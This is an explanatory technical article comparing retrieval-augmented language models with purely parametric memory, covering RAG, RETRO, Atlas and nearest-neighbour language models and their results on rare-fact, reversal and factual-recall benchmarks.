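# Retrieval-augmented models and purely parametric memory: when an external memory generalises better than weights alone

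## Answering from weights and answering from stored text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It can answer a question from its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards, or from an *external memory*, also called a *datastore*. The information stored in the weights is the model's *parametric memory*, and a model that answers from weights alone works *closed-book*. A datastore holds documents or records of past episodes outside the weights, and the system searches it when a question arrives. The *retriever* picks items from the datastore, and the *reader* is the model that receives them and produces the answer.

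Weights and stored text can both reproduce what went into them, but they differ on questions held out of training. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, point to a well-known case in which a language model that learned "X is Y's son" in training often fails on "Y is X's parent". The model readily makes the inference when the first sentence is in its input, so retrieving that sentence would fix the failure. On other held-out questions, retrieval hardly helps. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, suspect that reasoning-heavy questions require more computation over what the model already knows, which no document supplies.

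Retrieval in its current form dates from 2020. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a retriever and a language model together on raw text. Three months later Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a retriever over Wikipedia to a general text generator, and their abbreviation, RAG, became the approach's common name. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built RETRO, with a datastore of nearly two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, showed that a retrieval model with 11 billion parameters could learn to answer Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 64 examples. It beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on that set by almost three points.

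### How training puts a fact into weights

Take an invented fact: the architect Ilse Varnhem designed the Korrin lighthouse. Suppose that the training text contains the sentence "Ilse Varnhem designed the Korrin lighthouse". The model goes through it from left to right and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

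p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

After "Ilse Varnhem designed the", a good model would put a high probability on "Korrin". If the model being trained does not, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make "Korrin" more probable there, then moves on to the next piece of text. The procedure does not store the sentence as a unit. The sentence also trains the model only to produce the lighthouse's name after the architect's, not the reverse.

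*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model's predictions fit the text. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, so lower is better. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as random choice among four options. Singh and colleagues measure perplexity on the correct answer alone, averaging over its characters, with the question and any retrieved text already in the input. A model can raise the probability of the right answer and still rank a wrong one above it, so perplexity can improve when accuracy does not. In their experiments, retrieval improved answer perplexity most for small models but improved multiple-choice accuracy most for large ones.

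After training, the fact about the lighthouse is stored in weights that also store many other facts. Guu and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell what the network has stored and where, and that storing more takes a larger network. However, *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys evidence that the feed-forward layers of a transformer (the blocks that process each position separately) work roughly like a table of keys and values. Editing methods make use of this. ROME rewrites a single association with a small change to a middle layer, and MEMIT rewrites tens of thousands. But edits made one after another or in batches easily alter unrelated facts, and recall from weights is unreliable for rarely mentioned facts even without editing.

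A datastore of plain text is easier to maintain because people can read and rewrite it. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They gave the same model either a 2016 or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and asked who held each office. With the matching copy, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong copy, it correctly named 12% and 4%, respectively.

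Izacard and colleagues compared Atlas with T5, a model of the same size without retrieval. They trained both on a few hundred questions with the answers that were correct in 2017. On new questions about 2017, Atlas scored 57.7% and T5 scored 12.1%. When they replaced Atlas's stored text with a 2020 copy of Wikipedia, without further training, Atlas gave the 2020 answer 53.1% of the time. T5, which has no stored text to replace, gave it less than 3% of the time.

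### One retrieval, step by step

The pipeline of Singh and colleagues is recent and fairly typical. Here is how it would handle the question "Who designed the Korrin lighthouse?"

1. **Split.** The system cuts the documents into chunks of 900 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlap by about 28%, which makes it less likely that a cut separates a sentence from its context.
2. **Embed the chunks.** A separate neural network, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Its training places texts on similar matters close together.
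3. **Index.** A software library called FAISS groups and compresses the vectors, so that a search need not compare the question with every chunk. The compressed vectors for 20 billion tokens of text take up about 3 gigabytes.
4. **Embed the query.** The question passes through the embedding model and becomes a vector too.
5. **Take the top k.** The index returns the k chunks whose vectors best match the query vector. Here k is 5.
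6. **Put them before the question.** The system pastes the five chunks in front of the question. That is already enough to fill the reader's whole input window of 4,096 tokens.
7. **Answer.** The reader predicts the next tokens, exactly as it would without the chunks. Using information from the input in this way, with no change to the weights, is *in-context learning*.

The match in step 5 is an inner product. Write e(x) for the vector of question x and e(z) for the vector of chunk z; the score is then f(x, z) = e(x)·e(z). The two systems of 2020 went further and turned the scores into probabilities, p(z | x) ∝ exp f(x, z). Their readers work through each retrieved document separately, and the system averages the results, with more weight on the documents that the retriever ranked higher:

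p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x), summed over the top k documents z

This form lets the retriever learn without anyone labelling the right documents. Guu and colleagues show that training raises a document's score exactly when the correct answer y is more probable with that document than on average over the documents. RETRO instead keeps its retriever frozen and fetches new text for every 64 tokens.

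A retrieval-augmented model can miss an answer in its datastore because the right chunk ranks too low to reach the reader, or because the reader doesn't use it. The reader can also answer from its weights. On Natural Questions, RAG gave the correct answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained it. The experiments therefore compare weights alone with weights plus text, and none of them tests the text alone.

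### Explicit and latent tests

Whether the lookup is worth the trouble depends on how the question relates to the training text. An *explicit test* asks for trained information in the direction or task in which the model learned it. In a *latent test* the answer follows from trained information, but training never asked for it. The architect and the lighthouse give one example of each kind of held-out question:

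| Test | Question | What the training text holds | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Which building is the work of the architect Ilse Varnhem? | "Ilse Varnhem designed the Korrin lighthouse", in many documents | explicit |
| Rare fact | What did Ilse Varnhem design? | the same sentence, once, in an obscure document | explicit |
| Fact from after training | What did Ilse Varnhem design last year? | nothing | neither |
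| Reversal | Who designed the Korrin lighthouse? | the sentence, always with the architect first | latent |
| Combination | On which island does Ilse Varnhem's lighthouse stand? | the sentence and, in another document, "The Korrin lighthouse stands on Osmer" | latent |

When a closed-book model fails on a rare fact, it has seen that fact too few times in training, and more copies would probably help. When a fact dates from after training, the weights contain nothing to generalise from, so retrieval does better only because it supplies the missing information.

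The reversal failure is stranger. Lampinen and colleagues divide it into four conditions, according to whether the question runs forwards or backwards and whether the original sentence is in the input. They expect a trained model to fail only on the backward question without the sentence. Passing the other three would show that the model has stored the fact and can reverse it. Retrieval turns the hard condition into an easy one by adding the sentence to the input. The question and the sentence share the same names in either order, so a retriever has a good chance of matching them. The researchers build tests with the same structure from unused entries in a code and from objects in a maze that were never a goal in training.

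Retrieval is harder when an answer combines facts from separate documents. The document about Osmer may not mention Varnhem, so it may look unlike the question, and a single search can return only half of the information needed to answer.

A model can also pass a latent test without making the inference. If it has learned that birds have wings, and that eagles are often mentioned near birds in text, it can guess that eagles have wings even though that statement wasn't in its training data. This kind of statistical link is called an *associative cue*. Experimenters weaken such cues by choosing wrong options with the same associations as the right one.

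In *oracle retrieval*, the experimenter knows which item holds the needed information and makes sure the reader receives it, often along with a few irrelevant items, called *distractors*. This measures how well the reader uses the right text, not whether a real retriever would have found it.

### What makes a comparison fair

The closed-book model and the datastore should draw on the same text, because otherwise a win for retrieval may show only that more information helps. Borgeaud and colleagues report a perplexity of 22.96 on WikiText-103, a test set of Wikipedia articles, for a model without retrieval. Adding a datastore of 4 billion tokens from Wikipedia reduced it to 18.97. With the full datastore of nearly 1.8 trillion tokens it fell to 3.92, which they attribute partly to test passages that had leaked into the datastore, so the size of that drop is a poor measure of how much retrieval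 itself helps. Singh and colleagues handle the problem better by taking the training text and datastore from one corpus. They build two kinds of datastore, one from text the model has never seen and one from its own training text, to separate the value of new information from the value of easier access to old information.

The reader should also be the same. Atlas and PaLM differ in size, design and training text, so Atlas's three-point win is good evidence that retrieval saves parameters but weak evidence about anything else. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) compares ordinary GPT models with RETRO models trained on the same 330 billion tokens with the same schedules. Lampinen and colleagues computed the training loss on the same number of tokens for both of their models and used the retrieved text only as context. Matching models exactly is hard,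 because RETRO's extra parts add 8% to the parameters of its largest model and 30% to those of its smallest.

A retrieval model may also predict a test passage well by copying from a near-duplicate in its datastore. To check for this, Borgeaud and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that each 64-token test chunk shared with its closest matches in the training data. Retrieval still helped on chunks that shared no more than eight tokens in a row, and they concluded that their model, RETRO, both copies and generalises.

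Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt RETRO at a smaller scale and examined single tokens instead of chunks. Retrieval cut the prediction loss by 11% overall, but almost all of the gain came from tokens that also occurred in the retrieved text. On other tokens, retrieval made predictions very slightly worse on average. Their model was small and had about 2.5% of the original's data, so a larger one might do better on these tokens. Their finding still weakens the case for the eight-token threshold, because overlaps far shorter than eight tokens reduced the loss.

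Leaked exam questions are a cruder form of the same problem, but researchers can search a datastore for them. Izacard and colleagues estimated that 2.8% of the questions in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, had leaked into their web text. When they removed the suspect passages and ran the reader again, its score fell from 56.4% to 55.8%. The same check would take more work with a closed-book model, because researchers can't simply delete a passage from its weights.

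What should count as copying depends on the test. When the test asks for a rare or recent fact, the task is simply to read the answer from the retrieved text. In a reversal test, the retrieved chunk will unavoidably contain the name "Ilse Varnhem", but the datastore must not contain a sentence that already states the fact with the lighthouse first. Lampinen and colleagues criticise much earlier work on retrieval for not examining which kinds of generalisation retrieval supports. They note that in many cases the retrieved text might contain the test answer word for word, and training on that text would have worked just as well.

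## Looking up the training set word by word with nearest-neighbour language models

A language model can predict text better by searching its own training set, so training on a text does not do everything that retrieving it can do. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, tested this with a model trained on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Searching that text lowered the model's perplexity on held-out articles from 18.65 to 16.12, without adding text or changing any weights.

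The *k-nearest-neighbour language model*, or kNN-LM, looks up single words instead of chunks. It mixes the words it finds directly into the prediction and never adds retrieved text to the model's input, so in-context learning plays no part.

The design assumes that recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting what follows them. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote". An English speaker who can't name a Dickens novel can still tell that the same words could follow both.

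### From stored contexts to a prediction

To build the datastore, the trained model goes through the training text once more. At each position i, the context cᵢ is the text so far and wᵢ is the next token. The system takes a vector f(cᵢ) of 1,024 numbers from inside the network's last layer and stores it as a *key*, with wᵢ as its *value*. One entry from the sentence about the lighthouse would have a key representing "Ilse Varnhem designed the" and the value "Korrin". A training set of 103 million tokens yields 103 million entries.

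At test time the system computes f(x) for the new context x and fetches the k entries with the nearest keys. Khandelwal and colleagues set k to 1,024 and measured squared distance:

dᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(cᵢ)‖²

A softmax then converts the distances into probabilities. It gives each neighbour the weight exp(−dᵢ), so that near ones count for much more than far ones, and divides by the total. Neighbours with the same next token pool their shares:

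p_kNN(y | x) = [Σ exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours with wᵢ = y] / [Σ exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbours]

Finally, the system mixes this distribution with the model's own:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the datastore gets. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned it on held-out text, and 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103.

Suppose that a text has reached "They rowed the boat across the" and the search returns only three neighbours:

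| Next word in the training text | Squared distance d | exp(−d) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 |
| river | 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 |
| lake | 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

The two entries for "river" together give it a p_kNN of 0.91. If the model alone gives "river" a probability of 0.20, the mixture with λ = 0.25 gives it 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.20, or about 0.38. A word that follows none of the neighbours, such as "bay", has a p_kNN of zero and loses a quarter of the probability the model gave it. Mixing raises a word's probability only if its p_kNN is higher than the model's probability for it.

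One example from Khandelwal and colleagues comes from an article on a nineteenth-century rugby tour. The text breaks off after "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The language model alone gave that word a probability of 0.124. The nearest neighbours gave it 0.998, nearly all from a training sentence about the same tour's captain and his lasting impact on the development of the game. With the neighbours weighted at λ = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.34.

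Each datastore entry keeps the direction of the training text. The datastore can lead from the architect to the lighthouse but has no entry for the reverse direction. Results from kNN-LMs are therefore evidence about explicit tests, and the method can't be expected to help a model recall a fact in the reverse direction.

### Perplexity on Wikipedia and books

Khandelwal and colleagues ran four kinds of comparison, all with models of 247 million parameters:

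| Training text | Datastore | Test text | Model alone | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | the same | WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | the same | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

Only the first two rows separate the effect of easier access to old information from the effect of new information. In the third, the datastore holds thirty times as much text as the model was trained on, so some improvement is expected. But searching the large corpus also worked better than training on it, even with a datastore of only 1.6 billion tokens. A model trained on all 3 billion tokens reached 15.17. However, a network of 247 million parameters has little capacity to store information from 3 billion tokens, and a larger one would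 have retained more.

In the last row, a model trained on Wikipedia was tested on books. Adding a datastore of books lowered its perplexity by 14 points without further training, and the best λ rose to 0.65. The perplexity was still well above the 11.89 that a model trained on books achieved without a datastore.

These models are small by today's standards, and the gain from a datastore depends on model size. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, added datastores to four GPT-2 models. The smallest, a compressed version with 82 million parameters, improved by 3.41 points, while the largest, with 774 million, improved by only 0.80. Part of what a datastore adds to a small network is probably what a larger network would have learned from the same text.

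### Memorising the same text in weights

The datastore contains the training set word for word, but a network can also memorise its training set. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether a network that had done so could replace the datastore. They trained the same network again without dropout, a technique that makes memorising harder by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. The new network eventually predicted every training token correctly, but its perplexity on held-out text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the ordinary model.

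They then replaced the datastore with the memorising network and mixed the network's predictions with those of the ordinary model. This improved perplexity by only 0.1, whereas the datastore had improved it by 1.9.

The memorising network and the external datastore both held the full training text, but only the datastore helped. Khandelwal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training teaches a network to recognise similar contexts well, and that forcing it to memorise everything damages this ability. A kNN-LM leaves the network unchanged and stores the exact text outside it. The similarity measure matters as much as the storage. When they instead mixed in an n-gram model, which predicts from exact matches of the last few words, the gain was just 0.2.

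Xu and colleagues repeated the control by training a finished model further, without dropout, until it fitted its training text almost perfectly. Mixing its predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity only from 21.75 to 21.73, while using a datastore instead lowered it to 19.17. They also calculated that if the system could always pick the better of its two predictions for each token, perplexity would fall to 17.76 with the overfitted model and 14.23 with the datastore. The overfitted model evidently held useful information about some tokens, but its predictions for others were so wrong that a fixed mixture gained almost nothing.

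This result is the most relevant one in the kNN-LM literature for comparing weights with external memory, but it shows only that overfitting is a bad way to store a training set in weights. Other ways of using weights recover much of the gain.

### How much of the gain needs a datastore

Xu and colleagues noticed that p_kNN has nearly the same form as a model's ordinary output. An ordinary output layer compares the context vector with one stored vector for each word in the vocabulary (33,000 words here) and applies a softmax. A kNN-LM compares it with about 5,000 stored vectors per word. It also takes the context vector from an earlier point in the last layer, before the final feed-forward block.

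They separated these two differences by replacing the datastore with a second trained output layer, which had one vector per word and took the context from the earlier point. Mixing the two outputs lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, which they estimate is about 55% of the kNN-LM's gain. Using more vectors per word, up to nine, brought no consistent improvement, but perplexity fell almost linearly as they enlarged the datastore from 5% of the training set to all of it. About half of the gain therefore seems to come from a second representation of the context, and the rest from the stored examples or something associated with them.

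Nearest-neighbour retrieval may help partly because the search is approximate. To save time, the FAISS library finds only approximate nearest neighbours. Xu and colleagues expected an exact search to do better, but it raised perplexity from 19.17 to 19.74. They suspect that the imprecision keeps the datastore from fitting the training text too closely. Adjusting the sharpness of the softmax also changed perplexity by up to 3.7% in some settings.

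They also trained a second ordinary model that differed from the first only in its random starting weights, and averaged the two. This gave a perplexity of 18.94, slightly better than the best kNN-LM's 19.10, so a gain of this size doesn't prove that memory caused it. The datastore still helped when they combined it with several ordinary models, which suggests its benefit doesn't come only from averaging in another set of predictions.

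Xu and colleagues also considered a limit of the output layer known as the *softmax bottleneck*. A vector of about a thousand numbers has to determine the probabilities of tens of thousands of words, so no vector can produce some distributions. A datastore may help because it can express them. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*. For each test context, they searched for a vector that would make the model's own last layer reproduce the kNN-LM's prediction. They found vectors that did so almost perfectly, with a perplexity of 16.76 against the kNN-LM's 16.92 and the plain model's 20.13. The output layer can therefore express the better predictions, but the layers below it don't produce the vectors needed, and Chiang and colleagues leave open why.

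Their own proposal concerns irrelevant detail, which training statements often include and a question may leave out. They invented a village, Macondo, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sentences such as "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery". The test sentences left out the middle clause. This test is explicit because the direction stays the same, and it ought to be easy.

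After 16,000 training steps, the model gave the right name a typical probability of about 0.36 for parents with one child, where a perfect model would give 1. For parents with two children, it gave each name about 0.025, where a perfect model would give 0.5. Adding a datastore of the training sentences raised these probabilities to 0.40 and 0.053, but made almost no difference for parents with five children. Chiang and colleagues conclude that kNN-LMs generalise better here, which is true on average, although the datastore closed only a small part of the gap to a perfect model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much larger model, also failed a conversational version of the test after fine-tuning.

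They also trained a small network on the datastore's keys and values and mixed in its output instead of the datastore's. On Macondo, perplexity was 19.66 for the plain model, 17.69 with the datastore and 10.76 with the small network. On WikiText-103 the datastore did better, at 16.92 against 18.68 for the small network, but the network took less than 4% of the storage. Weights can evidently provide some of a datastore's benefit if they are trained on the right representation. MLP Memory, a later design, trains a network to imitate the retriever itself.

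### Repeated passages

A kNN-LM benefits from text that recurs across Wikipedia articles. In another example from Khandelwal and colleagues, a passage on the Gallipoli campaign appears almost word for word in both a training article and a test article. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how much such cases contribute. They removed from the datastore every run of eight or more words that also occurred in the evaluation text, along with the words around it.

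On WikiText-103, the removal raised the kNN-LM's perplexity from 16.12 to 18.05. Without the datastore, the model's perplexity is 18.65, so about three quarters of the gain had depended on the removed passages. On PG-19, a collection of books where long repetitions are rarer, the same removal raised perplexity from 43.93 to 44.97. The model alone has a perplexity of 50.95 there, so about 85% of the gain remained.

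Much of the 2019 result therefore comes from copying, but copying long passages can't explain all of it. Shorter overlaps may explain more. Norlund and colleagues point out that RETRO could use retrieval more deeply than a kNN-LM, because it feeds retrieved text into its lower layers while a kNN-LM adds it only at the output. Their results still suggested that RETRO relies on shared words, as Drozdov and colleagues had found for kNN-LMs.

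Drozdov and colleagues also let λ vary with the similarity of the nearest neighbour, so that the system relies on the datastore only when it finds a close match. This lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 to 15.50.

### Which words benefit

The gains from a datastore are uneven across tokens. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, compared a GPT-2 model with and without a datastore, token by token. The datastore lowered overall perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but it made only 42% of the tokens more probable and the other 58% less probable.

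Both can be true because, with λ = 0.25, a complete miss lowers a token's probability by only a quarter, while a hit can multiply it. In the rugby example the probability nearly tripled, enough to offset three complete misses in the perplexity average. When a model writes text, though, every slightly worse prediction is another chance for an error. In a study by Wang and colleagues, three professional editors compared pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model's 51% of the time. kNN-LMs also help less with multi-step reasoning, according to the literature review in *kNNProxy* (2026).

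One would expect an external memory to help most with rare words. Khandelwal and colleagues thought it did after reading through the cases in which the datastore had helped most, where they found names, facts and near-duplicates. But these successes can't show how often retrieval fails on similar words. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, counted all cases. They re-split WikiText-103 to put more rare words in the test set, and used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

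For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbours on average gave the correct token a lower probability than the model did. "FreeBSD", with six occurrences, got 0.029 from the neighbours and 0.320 from the model, while "Song", with 67,141, got 0.525 from the neighbours and 0.421 from the model. The main reason for the lower average is that the search fails to find the correct token. For tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, the correct token was missing from the 1,024 neighbours more than half of the time. The few keys for these rare tokens are scattered among the keys of other words, and the compression that makes the search practical distorts them more than the keys of frequent tokens.

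The evidence against the datastore is a little weaker than these figures suggest. Nishida and colleagues averaged plain probabilities, but the same increase in probability improves perplexity more when the token's probability was close to zero. A few such increases could improve perplexity on rare words even while the average probability drops. Still, retrieval misses the right entry half of the time even when the datastore contains it, so the datastore is a poor remedy for rarity.

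### Rare words in grammatical sentences

People can usually tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one even if the words in it are unusual, but language models do this much less well with rare words than with common ones. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, asked whether a datastore could narrow this gap. They drew on a theory from neuroscience that the brain has one system for slowly learning general patterns and another, in the hippocampus, for storing single experiences. If the second system makes people robust to rare words, a datastore might do the same for a model.

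Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.50. The pairs tested subject-verb agreement, questions with words like "who" and "what", and relative clauses. In "The painter that the critics admire is famous", for example, the nearby plural "critics" could lead a model to prefer "are". Liu and Kim used GPT-2 XL and a small GPT-2 trained on 50 million words of the kind a child might hear. They set k to 16 and λ to 0.25, and sorted the items by the average frequency of their content words.

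| Contrast | Model | Rare words, alone | Rare words, with datastore | Common words, alone | Common words, with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | small | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Agreement | XL | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Questions | small | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Questions | XL | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Relative clauses | small | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
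| Relative clauses | XL | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The gap between common and rare words narrowed in all six rows but never closed. On average, the datastore raised accuracy on rare words by 14 percentage points with the small model and 15 with the large one, and changed accuracy on common words little. In the row for questions with the small model, the gap shrank partly because accuracy on common words fell. Liu and Kim chose this configuration for the table because it generally worked well on rare words, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

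Retrieval fails on rare words in the experiment by Nishida and colleagues, but it helps here, probably because this task doesn't require predicting the rare word. In an agreement test, the model has to choose between "is" and "are" after an unusual subject, and those are among the most common words. A neighbour with quite different nouns can still supply the right verb form if its sentence is built the same way.

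Liu and Kim's further analyses fit this reading. When they searched by word meaning alone, accuracy mostly matched the plain model's or fell below it. Neighbours that contained the construction under test helped more with rare words than those that didn't. Even randomly chosen sentences with the right construction did at least as well as the most similar sentences without it. The measure of whether a sentence contained the construction is rough, since for agreement almost any sentence with a subject and a finite verb counted as a match.

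However, the retriever looks for nearby vectors rather than matching constructions, and how often the neighbours share the construction depends on the model that produced the vectors. For relative clauses with rare words, 70% of GPT-2 XL's neighbours contained a relative clause, compared with 15% of the small model's. The small model also gained less on those items, 17 points compared with GPT-2 XL's 29. Liu and Kim note that the datastore may be part of the cause, because speech to children may contain few relative clauses.

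## Questions about rare and recent facts

A kNN-LM often fails to find a rare word because it searches with only the context before the word. A question about a rare fact is usually easier to search with because it contains a rare name. For example, "What did Ilse Varnhem design?" shares the architect's name with the one document that answers it. A closed-book model is at a disadvantage because training adjusted its weights on that document only once, then kept adjusting them on other text.

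### How often a fact appears in training

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how several language models' accuracy on quiz questions varied with the number of relevant documents in their training data. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM got about 25% right when its training data held around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when it held ten thousand.

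The count of relevant documents is crude, since only a third of a sample of 300 such documents contained enough information to answer the question. Rare questions do not seem to be harder in themselves, because people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped steeply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on those that had few.

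"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" reports that accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Extrapolating from this trend, the paper estimates that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. Retrieval took far less compute. GPT-Neo models received the top three Wikipedia paragraphs from BM25, a retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. This improved accuracy at every frequency, and most of all on rare facts.

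### PopQA and the popularity threshold

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a test for the same problem. Their dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using 16 templates such as "Who was the director of [film]?" They measured the popularity of a question's subject by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Page views are only a proxy for how often the subject is mentioned in a model's training data, but they are available even when that data is secret.

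Without retrieval, the strongest GPT-3 model that Mallen and colleagues tested answered about a third of PopQA correctly. On the 4,000 least popular questions it got 19% right, hardly better than the 15% of a model with 6 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models improve mainly on popular facts, but Kandpal and colleagues, who measured rarity by counting documents, found that size also helped considerably with rare facts.

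Mallen and colleagues then put one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in front of each question. With a neural retriever called Contriever, GPT-3 gained 7 points, and a GPT-Neo model of 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 did alone. The gains came from the less popular subjects. On the most popular ones, GPT-3 did as well or better from its weights. The full breakdown for GPT-3 shows why:

| GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with Contriever | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
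|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 24% | 83% |
| wrong | right | 17% | 88% |
| right | wrong | 10% | 14% |
| wrong | wrong | 49% | 11% |

When retrieval corrected a wrong answer, the retrieved paragraph nearly always contained the right answer word for word, and the model only had to copy it. The gain on PopQA, an explicit test, is therefore better recall with no new inference.

Retrieval made answers worse when it fetched the wrong paragraph. Asked who directed the film *Black*, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali without retrieval. When the retriever supplied an article about the American director Noel Black, GPT-3 named him instead. In another case, retrieval led GPT-3 to confuse a singer-songwriter with a mathematician of the same name.

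Mallen and colleagues proposed Adaptive Retrieval, a rule under which the model retrieves text only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They used three quarters of the questions to set a separate threshold for each of the 16 question types, and tested the rule on the rest. The best version combined Contriever with GenRead, in which the model writes its own background passage. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because their weights were rarely more reliable than the retrieved text.

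The popularity threshold below which retrieval is worthwhile depends on the model and the retriever. A subject's popularity predicts what the weights hold about it, but retrieval does harm when it returns bad paragraphs, so a better retriever should raise the threshold.

### Scores of current models

Closed-book models have improved greatly since GPT-3. A common test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024 with 4,326 questions, mostly about obscure facts. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* after finding wrong answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on a measure that combines the share of all questions a model gets right with its accuracy on the questions it attempts.

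Scores on such questions depend partly on how willing a model is to guess. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the SimpleQA Verified test, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 the group began telling models that wrong guesses carry no penalty, and the average refusal rate among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%.

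Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder test of factual recall across professional fields. The best accuracy Artificial Analysis reported in early 2026 was 56%, though on an earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads that index with 54 to Fable 5.1's 46, so it must give fewer wrong answers.

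Search still adds a lot for many models, but some published comparisons can't show how much. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's factuality benchmark, has a closed-book test, with answers that all appear in Wikipedia, and a separate test for models with web search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the closed-book test and 83.8% on the search test, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure the effect of search.

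*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compares models on the same questions with and without search. The models scored about 99% without search on questions within their stored knowledge, so search could add little. On questions outside that knowledge, they scored between 19% and 39% without search, partly because they often declined to answer. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83% on these questions, while Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku improved little or not at all.

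### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

When a model misses a fact, retrieval can help by supplying what the weights never stored or by helping the model recall something they store but the question alone doesn't elicit. A plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish these two cases.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many failures are of each kind. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it supply the answer. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the article, two in the direction of the text and two reversed. To pass this second test, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly in most of its attempts.

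The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the gap, adding 20 points on the unpopular facts and 11 on the popular ones.

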